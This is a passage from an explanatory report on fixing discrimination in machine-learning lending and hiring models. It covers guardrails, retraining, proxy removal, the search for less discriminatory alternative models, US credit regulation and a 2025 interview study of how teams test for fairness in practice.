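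Remi can also use the rules as guardrails around the original program. When an applicant falls into an unfair region, the guardrail changes the decision or sends the application to a person. In the hiring example, guardrails reduced the number of flips from 2,250 to 2, while replacing the program with an ordinary decision tree trained on the altered applicants increased the number to 2,430. On neural networks, guardrails removed 40% to 70% of discriminatory decisions, more than the retraining methods did in Akash and colleagues' comparison.

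The guardrail is useful if a bank needs a quick repair or cannot retrain a model it bought from another company. But the reduction in discrimination partly depends on what counts as a decision. Passing an application to a person prevents the program from discriminating against the applicant, but that person still could, and the applicant may wait longer.

Some guardrails would be hard for a US lender to use. One of the published rules for the hiring program refers to the ethnicity of the altered applicant, so applying it requires knowing the real applicant's ethnicity. Most lenders don't have this information for loans other than mortgages, and using it to decide who gets a manual review could itself be disparate treatment. A lender would need to restrict the rules to unprotected attributes, even if that meant catching fewer cases or sending more people to review.

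### Retraining on discriminatory instances

A developer can also add discriminatory instances to the training data, giving both versions of each person the same answer, and retrain the model. Udeshi and colleagues reported that this improved fairness by up to 94% in their tests of Aequitas.

The developer has to choose that answer, which brings back the oracle problem. In the bank's scoring formula, for example, race matters only in a narrow band just below the approval line. If the developer labels both versions "approve", purple applicants in this band gain loans, whereas labeling both "deny" means green applicants lose them. Either choice can bring the causal score to 0.

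The bank has lent to green applicants in the band, so it can check its records to see how many repaid. If most did, approving both groups makes sense. The records contain less information about purple applicants, because the bank rejected them, but race was the only reason for those rejections.

Retraining can change decisions for applicants very different from the cases that the developer added. It can also reduce flips for one attribute while increasing them for another, as the Themis results for gender and race suggest. The developer should therefore repeat the whole test on new applicants for every protected attribute. Testing only the cases used for retraining would make the repair look better than it is.

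### Changing the inputs

If a gap comes from a proxy, removing the race column does little. On the Adult data, *FairLint-DL* found that race contributed almost nothing directly to predictions, with an importance of 0.010 against 0.891 for education. Yet the lowest rate of favourable predictions among racial groups was 0.564 times the highest.

A bank can remove the proxy instead, but it may lose useful information. If postcodes helped because they reflect house prices, the bank could replace them with the value of the applicant's own property. This might keep most of the accuracy without judging people by their neighbours, though property values may differ between groups too.

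A lender that closed the gap by setting different approval cut-offs for different races would replace possible disparate impact with clear disparate treatment. The 2026 rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which for-profit lenders could previously design for groups that had trouble getting credit. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible.

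### Searching for a fairer model

Another option is to look for a model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. It can exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

Suppose 1,000 green and 1,000 purple people apply to a bank, and 800 in each group would repay. Two models both reject every future defaulter, but each also rejects 120 people who would have repaid:

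| | Green repayers rejected | Purple repayers rejected | Accuracy | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 100 | 94% | 8 points |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 94% | 0 points |

If the bank had trained only Model A, it might have concluded that it could not reduce the gap without losing accuracy. It can search for a Model B by dropping different combinations of inputs, changing the training settings and retraining, as Upstart's monitor did. The developer uses applicants' race, or an estimate of it, to compare the finished models, but no model receives race as an input.

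The search can also produce an improvement that isn't real. Suppose 100 versions all have a true gap of 10 points, and the bank tests each on 1,000 applicants from each group, with approval rates near 50%. If the sampling errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 4.4 points. The effect is usually smaller when every version scores the same people, but the bank should still measure the chosen version's gap again on applicants it did not use in the search.

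Most real alternatives are somewhat less accurate, and the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much was acceptable. An accuracy loss of half a point might cost a large lender millions of dollars in defaults, or it might be smaller than the change from one routine update to the next. Converting the accuracy loss into expected financial losses and comparing these with the number of additional applicants approved at least gives both sides concrete figures to debate.

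Some critics regard the search itself as race-conscious. The CFPB made a related argument, warning that disparate-impact liability could lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies. Opponents of the rule answered that the CFPB had given no examples of this. Some lenders supported the rule but asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, partly because other laws require them to consider the effects of their policies.

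### How developers test in practice

Many software teams have no agreed process for any of this. De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024 for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025). The interviewees worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and a program that translates sign language into Portuguese.

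The teams had no standard method for fairness testing and mostly improvised it, repeating tests as problems came up. They concentrated on whether the training data represented different people, whether the system worked for diverse users and whether the model behaved consistently. Obstacles included poor data, too little time, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, and gaps in their knowledge of fairness.

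The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, all took place at one company, and none of the four projects involved lending. Banks with legal departments and regulators may well be more systematic, but they probably also spread responsibility across the team, as this company did. The researchers had planned to interview mainly testers, then found that data scientists were checking models and datasets, programmers were testing small pieces of code, and designers were looking for bias in the user interface. In a bank organised like this, several people could handle a flipped loan decision before anyone with the authority to change the model saw it.
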